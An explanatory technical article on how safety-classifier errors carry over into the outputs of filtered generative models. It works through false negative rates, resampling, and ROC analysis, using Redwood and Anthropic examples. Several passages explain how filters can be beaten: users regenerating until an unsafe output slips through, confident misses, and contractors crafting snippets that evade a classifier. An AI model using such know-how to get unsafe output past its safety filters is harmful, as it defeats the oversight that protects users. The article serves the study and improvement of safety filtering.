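# How safety classifier errors carry over into the outputs of filtered generative models

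## What a safety filter does, and what it assumes about its classifier

A safety filter checks a generative model's output before anyone sees it. The generator takes a prompt and returns a candidate output, such as text or an image. A second model, the safety classifier, scores how likely the candidate is to be unsafe, and the filter withholds it if the score is too high. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) points out that this separation lets the generator stay broadly capable while the developer updates the filter as policies change. Calling the combined system safe assumes that the classifier flags every unsafe output, because the filter removes only what the classifier flags. The classifier learned what "unsafe" means from examples, and its errors carry over into what the system delivers.

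Companies now time their releases by the quality of these classifiers. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei described several delays at Anthropic, the AI company he runs. In one of them, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

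### Score, threshold and verdict

This section uses Ball and Haupt's notation. Let y be an output, and let z(y) equal 1 if y is unsafe under the stated policy and 0 if it is not. A function that equals 1 on the members of a set and 0 everywhere else is called the indicator function of that set. So z is the indicator function of the true unsafe set, which contains every output that is in fact unsafe, regardless of how a classifier labels it.

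A deployed filter has no access to z. It uses a score t(y), usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ. A higher score means the classifier rates the output as more likely to be unsafe. The classifier flags the output (a "positive" verdict) if t(y) is at or above τ and accepts it otherwise. The outputs that score exactly τ make up the decision boundary.

Developers set τ at very different values. Ball and Haupt, working with Meta's openly available classifier Llama Guard 2, used 0.5. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, an early study of filtering from Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) flagged anything above roughly 0.002. Their generator continued short pieces of fan fiction, and their classifier had to catch any continuation in which a character suffered new physical harm. They chose the lowest threshold at which human raters still liked the filtered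 continuations about as well as unfiltered ones. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The Redwood and Anthropic teams both chose thresholds based on how much disruption of ordinary use they could tolerate, then had to run tests to find the resulting miss rate.

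A score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the output is unsafe only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of all outputs scored 0.3 are unsafe. Ordinary training choices can break calibration. For example, Ziegler and colleagues repeated the injurious examples in their training data up to five times to balance them against the far more numerous harmless ones, which by itself tends to push scores above the true frequencies. A badly calibrated classifier can still make a good filter, since the filter needs only the order of the scores and a sensible cut-off. A developer can set aside a batch of labelled outputs, known as a calibration set, to find that cut-off or to estimate error rates.

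### Truth against verdict

Every output is actually either safe or unsafe, and the classifier either flags it or accepts it, so there are four cases. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs for some mix of prompts and, for now, that we know which ones are unsafe.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
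| Truly safe | 19 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Three rates summarize the table. The base unsafe rate, u, is the share of the generator's unfiltered outputs that are truly unsafe (50 in 1,000, or 5%). It is defined for a specific generator and a specific prompt or mix of prompts, and it can be near zero for recipe requests and very high for requests from people trying to cause trouble. The false negative rate, β, is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts (5 in 50, or 10%). The false positive rate, α, is the share of truly safe outputs that it flags (19 in 950, or 2%).

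People who rely on the filter usually care about a fourth number, the unsafe share after filtering, which is the share of accepted outputs that are truly unsafe. Here it is 5 in 936, a little over 0.5%. It depends on u, α and β together, and is easy to confuse with β, which is almost twenty times larger in this example. Overall accuracy is less informative than it sounds. This classifier is right 97.6% of the time, but a filter that accepted everything would be right 95% of the time.

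In the story-filtering experiment, human labellers marked 2,447 of 100,033 test snippets as injurious, about 2.4%. The final classifier missed 2 of them, so β was under 0.1%. It also flagged 24.5% of the harmless snippets, or nearly 24,000 false alarms. This was acceptable for a story generator, which can simply try again, and the raters hardly noticed. It would be unacceptable for a commercial chatbot, which would turn away a quarter of its harmless conversations.

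Operators of live systems rarely see the whole table. They see only the bottom row, which shows how many outputs the classifier flagged and how many it accepted. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's production traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. Since every false positive is a flag, at most 0.05% of exchanges were false positives. The flag rate doesn't limit the number of misses, because a classifier that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero and miss every harmful exchange. For evidence about misses, the researchers used attacks on the system by people who were paid to attack it and spent more than 1,700 hours in total.

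### Ways of using the classifier

The simplest rule is refuse on flag: the system generates once, and if the classifier flags the result, the user gets a refusal. Commercial versions soften the refusal. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology question put to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system passes the question to a weaker model. Users can turn this switching off. According to Anthropic's help pages, a flagged conversation then pauses until they edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. The check can also run before the answer is finished. Cunningham and colleagues' "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and then the response in small batches as the generator writes it, because a passage that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to that particular question.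 To save money, they run a cheap classifier before an expensive one. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage, and only a flag there led to a refusal.

Resampling, known in statistics as rejection sampling, generates a new candidate instead of refusing when the classifier flags an output. This repeats until the classifier accepts a candidate or the system reaches a limit, which Ziegler and colleagues set at 100 attempts per prompt. Their classifiers flagged about 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of the candidates proposed during resampling. Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss the difference at length, but part of it probably arises because a prompt that leads naturally to a fight scene uses up many attempts and so supplies a disproportionate share of the candidates. Each new attempt is also another chance for the classifier to miss an unsafe output.

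A system can also generate a fixed number of candidates and deliver the one with the lowest risk score, which requires no threshold. This design depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy at the low end of the scale. The most damaging errors there are confident misses, which are unsafe outputs that the classifier scores as clearly safe. A threshold rule would let a confident miss through, but this design can also choose it over safe candidates.

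Steering uses the classifier earlier, while the output is still being generated. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step the system can compute the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change would most alter the score, and adjust the unfinished image to lower that score. For text, Ball and Haupt mention Plug-and-Play Language Models, which steers with signals from small models trained to recognise an attribute such as toxicity, and DExperts, which combines the main model's predictions with those of "expert" and "anti-expert" models. A steered system may never classify the finished output, so the classifier's errors appear as a general skew in what the generator produces.

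Finally, the developer can use the classifier during training and reward the generator for outputs that pass. The generator can then learn the classifier's mistakes. Ball and Haupt argue that training a model simply to avoid flags often pushes it towards the decision boundary, and they propose rewarding distance from the boundary instead. They tested the idea by comparing models trained this way with the same models before that training, each behind a filter. They used a separate language model, GPT-4.1, as a judge, which labels outputs as harmful or not for the evaluation but has no part in filtering them. The judge can also be wrong. Their scoring rule automatically gave every refusal the best possible mark for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness, so a filter could look safe just by producing many refusals.

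These designs combine freely. A developer might train a generator against one classifier and then refuse on flag with another.

### The true set and the classifier's set

U is the true unsafe set, and F is the set of outputs that the classifier flags, those with t(y) at or above τ. If the filter uses z, it blocks every member of U, which proves that the filtered generator never delivers anything unsafe. Such a filter relies on an oracle, an idealised source of always-correct answers about whether an output is unsafe. Some results in learning theory assume one.

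A real system uses a classifier instead of the oracle. The one-line proof still works with F in place of U throughout, but its conclusion is now nearly trivial, since it shows that the system never delivers an output that its own classifier would flag. The unsafe outputs that get through are those in U but not in F. In the example above, they make up a share u × β of everything the generator produces, which is 10% × 5%, or 5 outputs in 1,000. The 19 safe outputs that the filter blocked by mistake are in F but not in U.

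Developers use a classifier in place of human review because having people check every output would cost too much. Ziegler and colleagues assume that careful human review can reliably identify catastrophic outputs. A team might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but it could not afford to have them examine hundreds of millions in use. The classifier is a cheaper approximation of that review, trained on the outputs people had time to examine.

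β depends on the cases used to measure it, because it is an average over the unsafe outputs that a particular generator produces for particular prompts. Changing the generator or the prompts can change β even if F stays the same. Contractors also tried to beat the same classifier that missed 2 injurious snippets in 2,447. With a tool that suggested word substitutions, they took 26 minutes on average to write an injurious snippet that it scored as safe. Part of U had been outside F all along, but the story generator seldom produced snippets there on its own.

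One response is to make F larger than necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign. A large margin let Anthropic release Fable 5 while it continued to work on the classifiers. It estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have taken weeks or months. The margin helps catch unsafe outputs that score just under the old threshold, but it does little about confident misses, which score far below it and are still accepted unless the margin is enormous.

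### Who decides what is truly unsafe

So far U has stood for the truth, but in practice some people write a definition of it and others apply that definition. Ziegler and colleagues defined injury and hired contractors to label each snippet "injurious", "non-injurious" or "Unsure". For training they cautiously counted every "Unsure" as injurious, but another team could reasonably have done the opposite and ended up with a different classifier. When contractors later submitted attacks on the finished classifiers, two other people labelled each snippet and a third settled disagreements. The need for a third labeller even on whether somebody in a story gets hurt suggests that settled labels for "assists with weapons development" are much harder to get.

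The policy that a classifier enforces can change. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules for biology, which it calls a constitution, to spell out permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's only report on misses was that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

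The number of diverted questions that count as errors depends on whether they are judged against the written policy or against the harm it was meant to prevent. When someone asked Fable 5 about a blood test in June, flagging the question was correct under a rule that blocks nearly all biology. Judged by the harm, it was a false positive, which is how Anthropic counts it. The same ambiguity affects false negatives, where the stakes are higher. If the written policy leaves out some dangerous kind of output, a classifier that follows the policy perfectly will accept it, and β will not include that error. All the rates in the table are therefore relative to a policy and to the people who labelled by it. A developer who revises the policy changes u, α and β without changing the generator or the classifier.

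## How error rates determine the unsafe share of delivered outputs

A developer who has settled on a policy and knows u, α and β under it can use elementary probability to calculate the chance that the system delivers something unsafe. That chance depends heavily on what the system does after the classifier flags an output. On a very risky prompt, a classifier that misses 2% of unsafe outputs can lead to an unsafe delivery 2% of the time if the system refuses after a flag, or 73% of the time if it keeps trying.

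### One prompt, one try or many

Take a single prompt, and let u, α and β describe the outputs that the generator produces for it. A candidate is unsafe and gets past the classifier with probability uβ. It is safe and gets past with probability (1 − u)(1 − α). The sum is the probability that the classifier accepts a candidate:

s = uβ + (1 − u)(1 − α)

Under refuse on flag, the user receives an unsafe output with probability uβ, a safe one with probability (1 − u)(1 − α), and a refusal otherwise. The false positive rate α does not affect uβ, because a false alarm only replaces a safe, useful answer with a refusal. Since u is at most 1, the probability of an unsafe output on any prompt is at most the β for that prompt.

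Resampling removes this ceiling. Suppose the tries are independent and the system continues until the classifier accepts something. An unsafe delivery on try number k needs k − 1 flags and then an unsafe candidate that the classifier misses, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × uβ. Adding this up over every k gives a geometric series with the total

uβ / s

If the system gives up and refuses after N tries, the series stops at N and the total is

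(uβ / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the probability that the classifier accepts an output within N tries. When N is 1, the product is uβ, the same result as for refuse on flag.

Allowing more tries cannot lower the unsafe share of delivered outputs, because the first factor, uβ/s, does not depend on N. The generator starts afresh on each try, so an output that the classifier accepts on the fiftieth try is exactly as likely to be unsafe as one it accepts on the first. With more tries, the system delivers outputs in some cases where it would otherwise have refused, and a fraction uβ/s of those outputs are unsafe.

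For example, suppose β = 0.02, α = 0.25, and u = 0.99, so nearly everything the generator produces for the prompt is unsafe. Then uβ = 0.0198, (1 − u)(1 − α) = 0.0075, and s = 0.0273.

| Tries allowed | Unsafe output | Safe output | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98% | 0.75% | 97.27% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 6.6% | 75.8% |
| 100 | 68.0% | 25.7% | 6.3% |
| No limit | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Unsafe deliveries outnumber safe ones by 2.64 to 1 in every row. When there are few tries, the risk of an unsafe delivery grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, and it never exceeds N × uβ.

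Users can also do the resampling themselves. If a system refuses flagged outputs but lets people regenerate without limit, someone who wants an unsafe output can keep trying past safe ones until an unsafe one gets through. Their chance of success within N tries is 1 − (1 − uβ)^N, which in this example is about 18% after ten tries and 86% after a hundred. The ceiling of β applies to each attempt, so it protects against a determined user only if something limits the number of attempts.

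### Why false alarms matter when the system retries

The formula for unlimited resampling is easier to read as odds. The generator's raw outputs are unsafe with odds of u to 1 − u. For the outputs that the classifier accepts, the odds are

(u / (1 − u)) × (β / (1 − α))

The filter multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by β/(1 − α), where β is the chance of accepting an unsafe output and 1 − α is the chance of accepting a safe one. In the example this is 0.02/0.75, so the filter divides the odds by 37.5. That is a large improvement, but the generator started at 99 to 1, so the odds that a delivered output is unsafe are still 2.64 to 1.

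The false positive rate matters here because resampling ends harmlessly only when the classifier accepts a safe candidate. Consider a story that has reached the start of a brawl, with u = 0.5. With the same β and α as before, unlimited resampling delivers an unsafe continuation 2.6% of the time. Now suppose the classifier has the same miss rate but flags 95% of the safe continuations. The unsafe share rises to 28.6% because the system discards nearly all the safe candidates. Refuse on flag carries a risk of 1% in both cases.

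A stricter threshold, though usually advised, can make delivered outputs less safe under unlimited resampling, because lowering the threshold reduces β but raises α. Suppose a stricter setting halves β to 0.01 but raises α from 0.25 to 0.75. Under refuse-on-flag, the risk halves. Under unlimited resampling, the risk multiplier β/(1 − α) rises from about 0.027 to 0.04.

### A mix of prompts

Real traffic contains many kinds of prompt, and averaging over them too early gives badly wrong answers. Suppose 99% of prompts have u = 0.01 and 1% have u = 0.99, with β = 0.02 and α = 0.25 for both. The expected numbers of unsafe deliveries per million prompts are roughly as follows.

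| Rule | From 990,000 ordinary prompts | From 10,000 risky prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse on flag | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Up to 10 tries | 270 | 1,750 | 2,020 |
| No limit | 270 | 7,250 | 7,520 |

Unlimited resampling thus gives an unsafe share of about 0.75%. Averaging u over all prompts first gives 0.0198, and putting that into uβ/s gives 0.054%, about one-fourteenth of the correct figure.

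The pooled calculation gives the unsafe share of accepted outputs when the system tries each prompt once. The classifier then blocks most outputs from the risky prompts, so they supply only about 0.04% of all accepted outputs. Unlimited resampling continues until every prompt has an accepted output, so the risky prompts supply the full 1%, about 27 times as much. The correct figure for resampling is the average of uβ/s over prompts, whereas the pooled figure is the average of uβ divided by the average of s. Even with a billion prompts, generating one output for each, running the classifier and counting the misses among the accepted outputs will still give 0.054%.

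### The injury filter, prompt by prompt

Ziegler and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how often their story filter failed. They compared four classifiers: a baseline and three trained on successively larger collections of attacks. The last is the classifier described earlier, and the other three had similar thresholds and false positive rates.

The classifiers flagged 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of resampling candidates, which shows how much the prompts differed in difficulty. If every prompt had been equally easy, the 75% acceptance rate would have meant 1.3 tries per completion on average, but accepting only 40–50% of candidates means 2 to 2.5 tries. Some prompts must have taken far more tries than average, and a test set with only one try per prompt under-represents those prompts among its accepted snippets.

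Their correction gives each prompt a weight equal to one divided by its acceptance probability. A prompt whose outputs the classifier accepts one time in fifty appears among accepted snippets a fiftieth as often as it should, so it gets a weight of 50. To estimate a prompt's acceptance probability, they generated 100 completions for it and counted how many the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the accepted snippets that human labellers marked as injurious, divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets.

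| Classifier | Misses in 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| + manual attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| + paraphrased attacks | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The final classifier had 2 misses among the roughly 74,000 snippets it accepted, or 2.7 per 100,000. Weighting changed this only slightly, to the published estimate of 2.2 per 100,000. The weights add up to roughly the number of test prompts, about 100,000, so this estimate means that both misses were on easy prompts with weights close to 1. But weights in the sample ranged up to 100, and one more miss on a prompt with that weight would have added about 100 failures per 100,000, some 45 times the published estimate. Ziegler and colleagues think it likely that their data missed a few heavily weighted failures,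 and that even their wide intervals are too narrow.

They say weighting is needed because the classifier may miss more on prompts that lead naturally to injury. The bias also arises when β is the same for every prompt, as in the earlier example, where the gap was fourteenfold. If β rises with u, the gap is larger. Redwood Research later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injurious completion, and that it had fallen short.

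### How many tries to allow

Most of the theory on this subject comes from work on mathematics and programming, where a system generates many candidate answers and a "verifier", such as a set of automatic tests, accepts or rejects them. The results also apply to safety filtering if "correct" is read as "safe". What that literature calls a false positive, a wrong program that passes the tests, then corresponds to an unsafe output that the classifier misses.

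Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this setting to argue against the popular hope that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. For two collections of small programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, they took each task's original tests as the verifier and ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct. If a weak model retries until its program passes the verifier, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For many models, this limit was lower than the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model.

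Stroebl and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up earned nothing. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the tries themselves carried no penalty. The rate of wrong acceptances rose with the number of tries, even though each try is independent of the last, because models finish the easy tasks within a few tries and wrong programs are more likely to pass on the tasks that remain. The steepness of the rise varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not find out why.

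The best limit on tries depends on the mix of prompts. Let a safe output have a value of 1, an unsafe one −c, and a refusal 0. For a single prompt, the expected value of allowing N tries is the probability of any delivery times a fixed amount, which is positive only if (1 − u)(1 − α) is greater than cuβ. More tries raise the probability of delivery and so enlarge the expected gain or loss. The best policy for one prompt is therefore either to retry without limit or not to generate at all, and an intermediate limit makes sense only when the kind of prompt is unknown. In the 99-to-1 mix above, the best limit is five tries if the harm from an unsafe output is 10 times the value of a safe one, three tries if it is 100 times, and one try, meaning refuse on flag, if it is 1,000 times. Misuse filters usually guard against harms near the top of that range, so few retries are best for them, while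 a story generator can allow more because its failures do little harm.

The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software, with a language model checking each proposed fix. With only one attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good fixes and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked best. The same trade-off between blocking bad outputs and losing good ones applies to safety filters.

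### The general formula

Iyengar proves an exact formula for the probability of delivering a safe output, including in systems with several generators. With one generator, this probability is ((1 − u)(1 − α)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), the counterpart of the unsafe probability derived above. As N grows, this probability approaches the classifier's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are safe.

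With several generators, suppose generator m supplies n_m candidates and has its own rates u_m and β_m and acceptance probability s_m. The system picks at random among the candidates that the classifier accepts. The probability that it delivers an unsafe output is

∫₀¹ Σ_m n_m u_m β_m (1 − s_m x)^(n_m − 1) Π_(l≠m) (1 − s_l x)^(n_l) dx

In the proof, each candidate arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and the first accepted candidate to arrive is delivered. This is equivalent to picking an accepted candidate at random. An unsafe candidate from generator m that arrives at time x is delivered if the classifier accepts it and no other accepted candidate arrived earlier. A candidate from generator m is unsafe and accepted with probability u_m β_m. For each other candidate, from generator l, the probability that it was not both accepted and earlier is 1 − s_l x. Multiplying these probabilities,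 summing over candidates and integrating over x gives the formula.

The main assumption is that candidates are independent once the prompt is fixed. A generator that keeps returning near-copies of one answer violates this assumption, and Iyengar notes that the predictions may then be wrong, especially for large N. The other danger is using one pooled rate for cases that differ, as with the story filter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from a standard mathematics benchmark in 27% of tries on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. For the bug-fixing agent, a checker with a separate error rate for each bug gave a forecasting error of 2.74 percentage points, compared with 5.35 for a checker with one pooled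 rate.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), tested how well the limit for large N predicts results after a modest number of attempts. They define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. In safety terms this is u − uβ/s, the reduction in the unsafe share. They paired 12 language models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains matched the measured ones well, and more closely at ten attempts than at three. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers. Strong models especially tended to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had written. The evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and exam questions, but it is a reason to measure β separately when the safety classifier and the generator come from the same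 model family.

When the verifier rejected all ten attempts, their procedure returned the last one anyway. That makes sense for a maths problem, where a doubtful answer does no harm, but a safety filter must not do the same. For the prompt with u = 0.99, this rule would deliver an unsafe output 93% of the time with ten tries, compared with 17.5% if the system refused after ten rejections.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the same improvement through Youden's index, a standard summary of how well a test separates two groups. For a safety classifier it is J = 1 − α − β, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random. Some algebra on the formulas above gives the reduction in the unsafe share:

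u − uβ/s = u(1 − u)J / s

The expected number of tries is 1/s. For the classifier in the introductory table, with u = 0.05, α = 0.02 and β = 0.1, J is 0.88 and s is 0.936. The unsafe share therefore falls by 4.5 percentage points, from 5% to 0.53%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also impose a coverage constraint, which limits how far the delivered outputs may depart from what the generator would normally produce. Unlimited resampling makes every accepted output 1/s times likelier than it was before filtering, so it breaks the constraint whenever the cap is below 1/s. In the 99-to-1 mix, this factor is only 1.3 on the ordinary prompts but 37 on the risky ones, where the system delivers answers that the generator hardly ever produces. To meet the constraint, they accept some rejected candidates with a small probability. A safety filter can refuse instead, so 1/s is more useful there as a warning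 sign. A developer can estimate it for each prompt without labels by counting flags.

### When the generator changes

All these results treat β as fixed, but β changes with the generator even if the classifier stays the same. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from 17 models passed HumanEval's original tests. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o, and closely tracked the models' ability. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests don't catch.

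This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have more errors among their passing programs. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which corresponds to β. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which corresponds to the unsafe share after filtering. A stronger model's mistakes pass more often, but it makes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable. The same compensation isn't guaranteed with a safety filter, because a more capable generator writes better programs almost by definition but doesn't necessarily produce fewer unsafe outputs when a user asks for them. If u stays the same and β rises, the unsafe share goes up.

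For classifiers that give a score, recalibration may solve much of this. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score the quality of answers, on answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. With the threshold reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would give. The equivalent for a safety filter is to hold the false positive rate constant when the generator changes, then measure β again.

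### Delivering the lowest-risk candidate

A system that generates N candidates and delivers the one with the lowest risk score needs a separate analysis. For this case, Iyengar groups the scores into bands. The system delivers from a given band if at least one candidate falls there and none falls in a lower-risk band. Let A be the probability that a candidate scores in the given band or a riskier one, and B the probability that it scores in a riskier one. The system delivers from the band with probability A^N − B^N. Multiplying this probability by the unsafe share of the band's outputs and summing over all bands gives the unsafe share of delivered outputs.

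As N grows, the selected output increasingly comes from the lowest score band, so the unsafe share of delivered outputs approaches the unsafe share within that band. Under a threshold rule, the unsafe share is an average over everything the classifier accepts. Picking the best score makes it depend instead on outputs at the extreme end of the scale, which include any unsafe outputs the classifier confidently rates as safe.

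Suppose the 1,000 outputs from the introductory table have these scores:

| Risk score | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe share of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 2 | 200 | 0.99% |
| From 0.01 up to the threshold | 3 | 731 | 0.41% |
| At or above the threshold | 45 | 19 | 70.3% |

Under the threshold rule, 0.53% of delivered outputs are unsafe. If the system instead generates a batch of candidates and picks at random from the lowest-risk band available, the unsafe share is the generator's own 5% with one candidate and 0.71% with three. It then rises to 0.93% with ten candidates and approaches 0.99% as the batch grows. Two unsafe outputs that the classifier confidently rates as safe are enough to make a large batch worse than a batch of three, and worse than the threshold rule.

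Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether real scores behave like this. On one mathematics benchmark in Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal for search methods that use a verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue. These methods beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it with many.

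### The ROC curve and the lowest scores

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the ROC curve, which plots how a classifier's two error rates trade off, to relate the threshold rule to the lowest-risk rule. For a safety filter, the horizontal axis shows the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts (β), and the vertical axis shows the share of safe outputs that it accepts (1 − α). Each threshold is one point on the curve. A filter that accepts everything is at the top right, and tightening the threshold moves it towards the origin at the bottom left. For a given prompt, this curve and u determine the unsafe share under both rules, so no other property of the classifier affects it.

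When a developer makes the threshold so strict that the classifier accepts almost nothing, the unsafe share approaches

u / (u + (1 − u)k)

where k is the slope of the curve at the origin. This slope shows how many times likelier a safe output is than an unsafe one to get the very lowest scores. The lowest-risk rule approaches the same limit as the number of candidates grows, so neither rule can escape a classifier with a poor slope. For the prompt with u = 0.99, bringing the unsafe share down to 1% takes a k of about 9,800. The limit is zero only if some safe outputs score lower than every unsafe one, or k is infinite, and a confident miss at the very bottom of the scale rules out the first of these.

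If the curve is concave, meaning that it bends steadily downwards, lower scores always go with a better ratio of safe to unsafe outputs. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with such a curve, extra candidates never make the results worse, and a threshold does at least as well as picking the best score for the same average number of tries. The curve in the three-band example above isn't concave, because the middle band has a better ratio of safe to unsafe outputs than the lowest one, so extra candidates could make the results worse.

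Dorner and colleagues' most awkward result for safety testing is that performance at lenient thresholds can't predict performance at strict ones. Performance at lenient thresholds, where the system needs few tries, depends on the top right of the ROC curve, which may have little to do with the part near the origin that determines performance at strict thresholds. For any set of results up to a given average number of tries, they construct two scores that fit equally well. As the threshold tightens further, the outputs selected by one score end up always right, and those selected by the other end up always wrong. If the curve must be concave, the second score can at worst stop improving performance, but the earlier results still can't show whether stricter thresholds will bring no further gain, perfection, or something in between.

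They saw a milder version in practice when they had a small model answer grade-school maths problems and used two other models, one eight times the size of the other, as verifiers. The two verifiers did equally well with few tries and differed clearly only with more. A developer who checks a safety classifier at a threshold of 0.5 therefore learns little about how it behaves at 0.002, and has to collect labels at the setting the system will use.

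### Failures over millions of outputs

The expected number of unsafe deliveries is the number of prompts times the average risk per prompt, even if failures cluster, for instance because thousands of people send the same prompt. At the final story filter's estimated rate of 2.2 failures per 100,000, 100 million completions would include about 2,200 with injuries, or 5,600 at the upper end of the published interval. If failures are independent, the chance of having none drops below half after about 31,500 completions. The rate would have to be more than 2,000 times lower for the expected number of failures in 100 million completions to fall below one.

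These totals also assume that the mix of prompts stays as it was in testing. Suppose the share of risky prompts in the earlier mix doubles from 1% to 2%, perhaps because users learn of a new trick. The expected number of unsafe deliveries per million prompts then rises from about 400 to 590 under refuse on flag, and from about 7,500 to 14,800 under unlimited resampling.

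## Missed unsafe outputs near the decision boundary and far from it

The false negative rate β counts every miss equally, but slightly lowering the threshold catches only misses near the decision boundary, not unsafe outputs that the classifier confidently scored as safe. Two classifiers with the same β can therefore differ in how many of their misses a small threshold change would catch.

### Counting misses score by score

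Let g(t) be the share of the generator's outputs that score t, and let r(t) be the share of those outputs that are truly unsafe. The misses then add up to

uβ = Σ g(t) r(t), summed over all scores t below τ

A range of classifier scores can contribute many missed unsafe outputs if it contains relatively few outputs but a large share are unsafe, or if it contains a huge number of outputs and only a small share are unsafe.

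Suppose a classifier accepts 100,000 outputs. It scores 2% of them just below the threshold, and 40% of these are unsafe. It scores the other 98% as clearly safe, but 0.1% of those are unsafe in case A and 1% in case B.

| Score | Outputs | Unsafe in case A | Unsafe in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Clearly safe | 98,000 | 98 | 980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 898 | 1,780 |

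In case A, about 89% of the missed unsafe outputs lie near the decision boundary. In case B, 55% of the misses are outputs the classifier rated as clearly safe, even though it is right about 99% of the outputs it gives that rating.

Now the developer lowers the threshold far enough to flag all 2,000 borderline outputs. In both cases the filter blocks 800 more unsafe outputs and 1,200 more safe ones, which adds about 1.2 percentage points to the false positive rate. The unsafe share of what remains falls from 0.9% to 0.1% in case A, but only from 1.8% to 1% in case B. Any further reduction would mean blocking many safe outputs for each unsafe one caught. In case B, if the scores within the clearly safe group carry no information, the ratio is 99 to 1, so halving the remaining misses would mean blocking about 48,500 safe outputs.

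When unsafe outputs are rarer, r(t) falls, so lowering the threshold blocks more safe outputs for each unsafe one. If the odds that an output is unsafe drop to a tenth, the borderline group goes from 40% unsafe to about 6%, and blocking that group stops 15 safe outputs for each unsafe one, up from 1.5. The split between boundary errors and confident misses depends only on how the classifier scores unsafe outputs, because g(t) r(t) equals u times the share of unsafe outputs that score t. Many safety benchmarks are about half unsafe, so they understate how many safe outputs a low threshold would block for each unsafe one on ordinary traffic.

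Some guard models (safety classifiers built from language models) have an intermediate label that works like a second threshold. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes a classifier that checks the reasoning a model writes before its answer and has a middle category, "potentially harmful". Counting that category as safe raised precision on one benchmark from 0.830 to 0.964, which means false alarms fell from 17% of all flags to under 4%, but it also let more borderline harm through.

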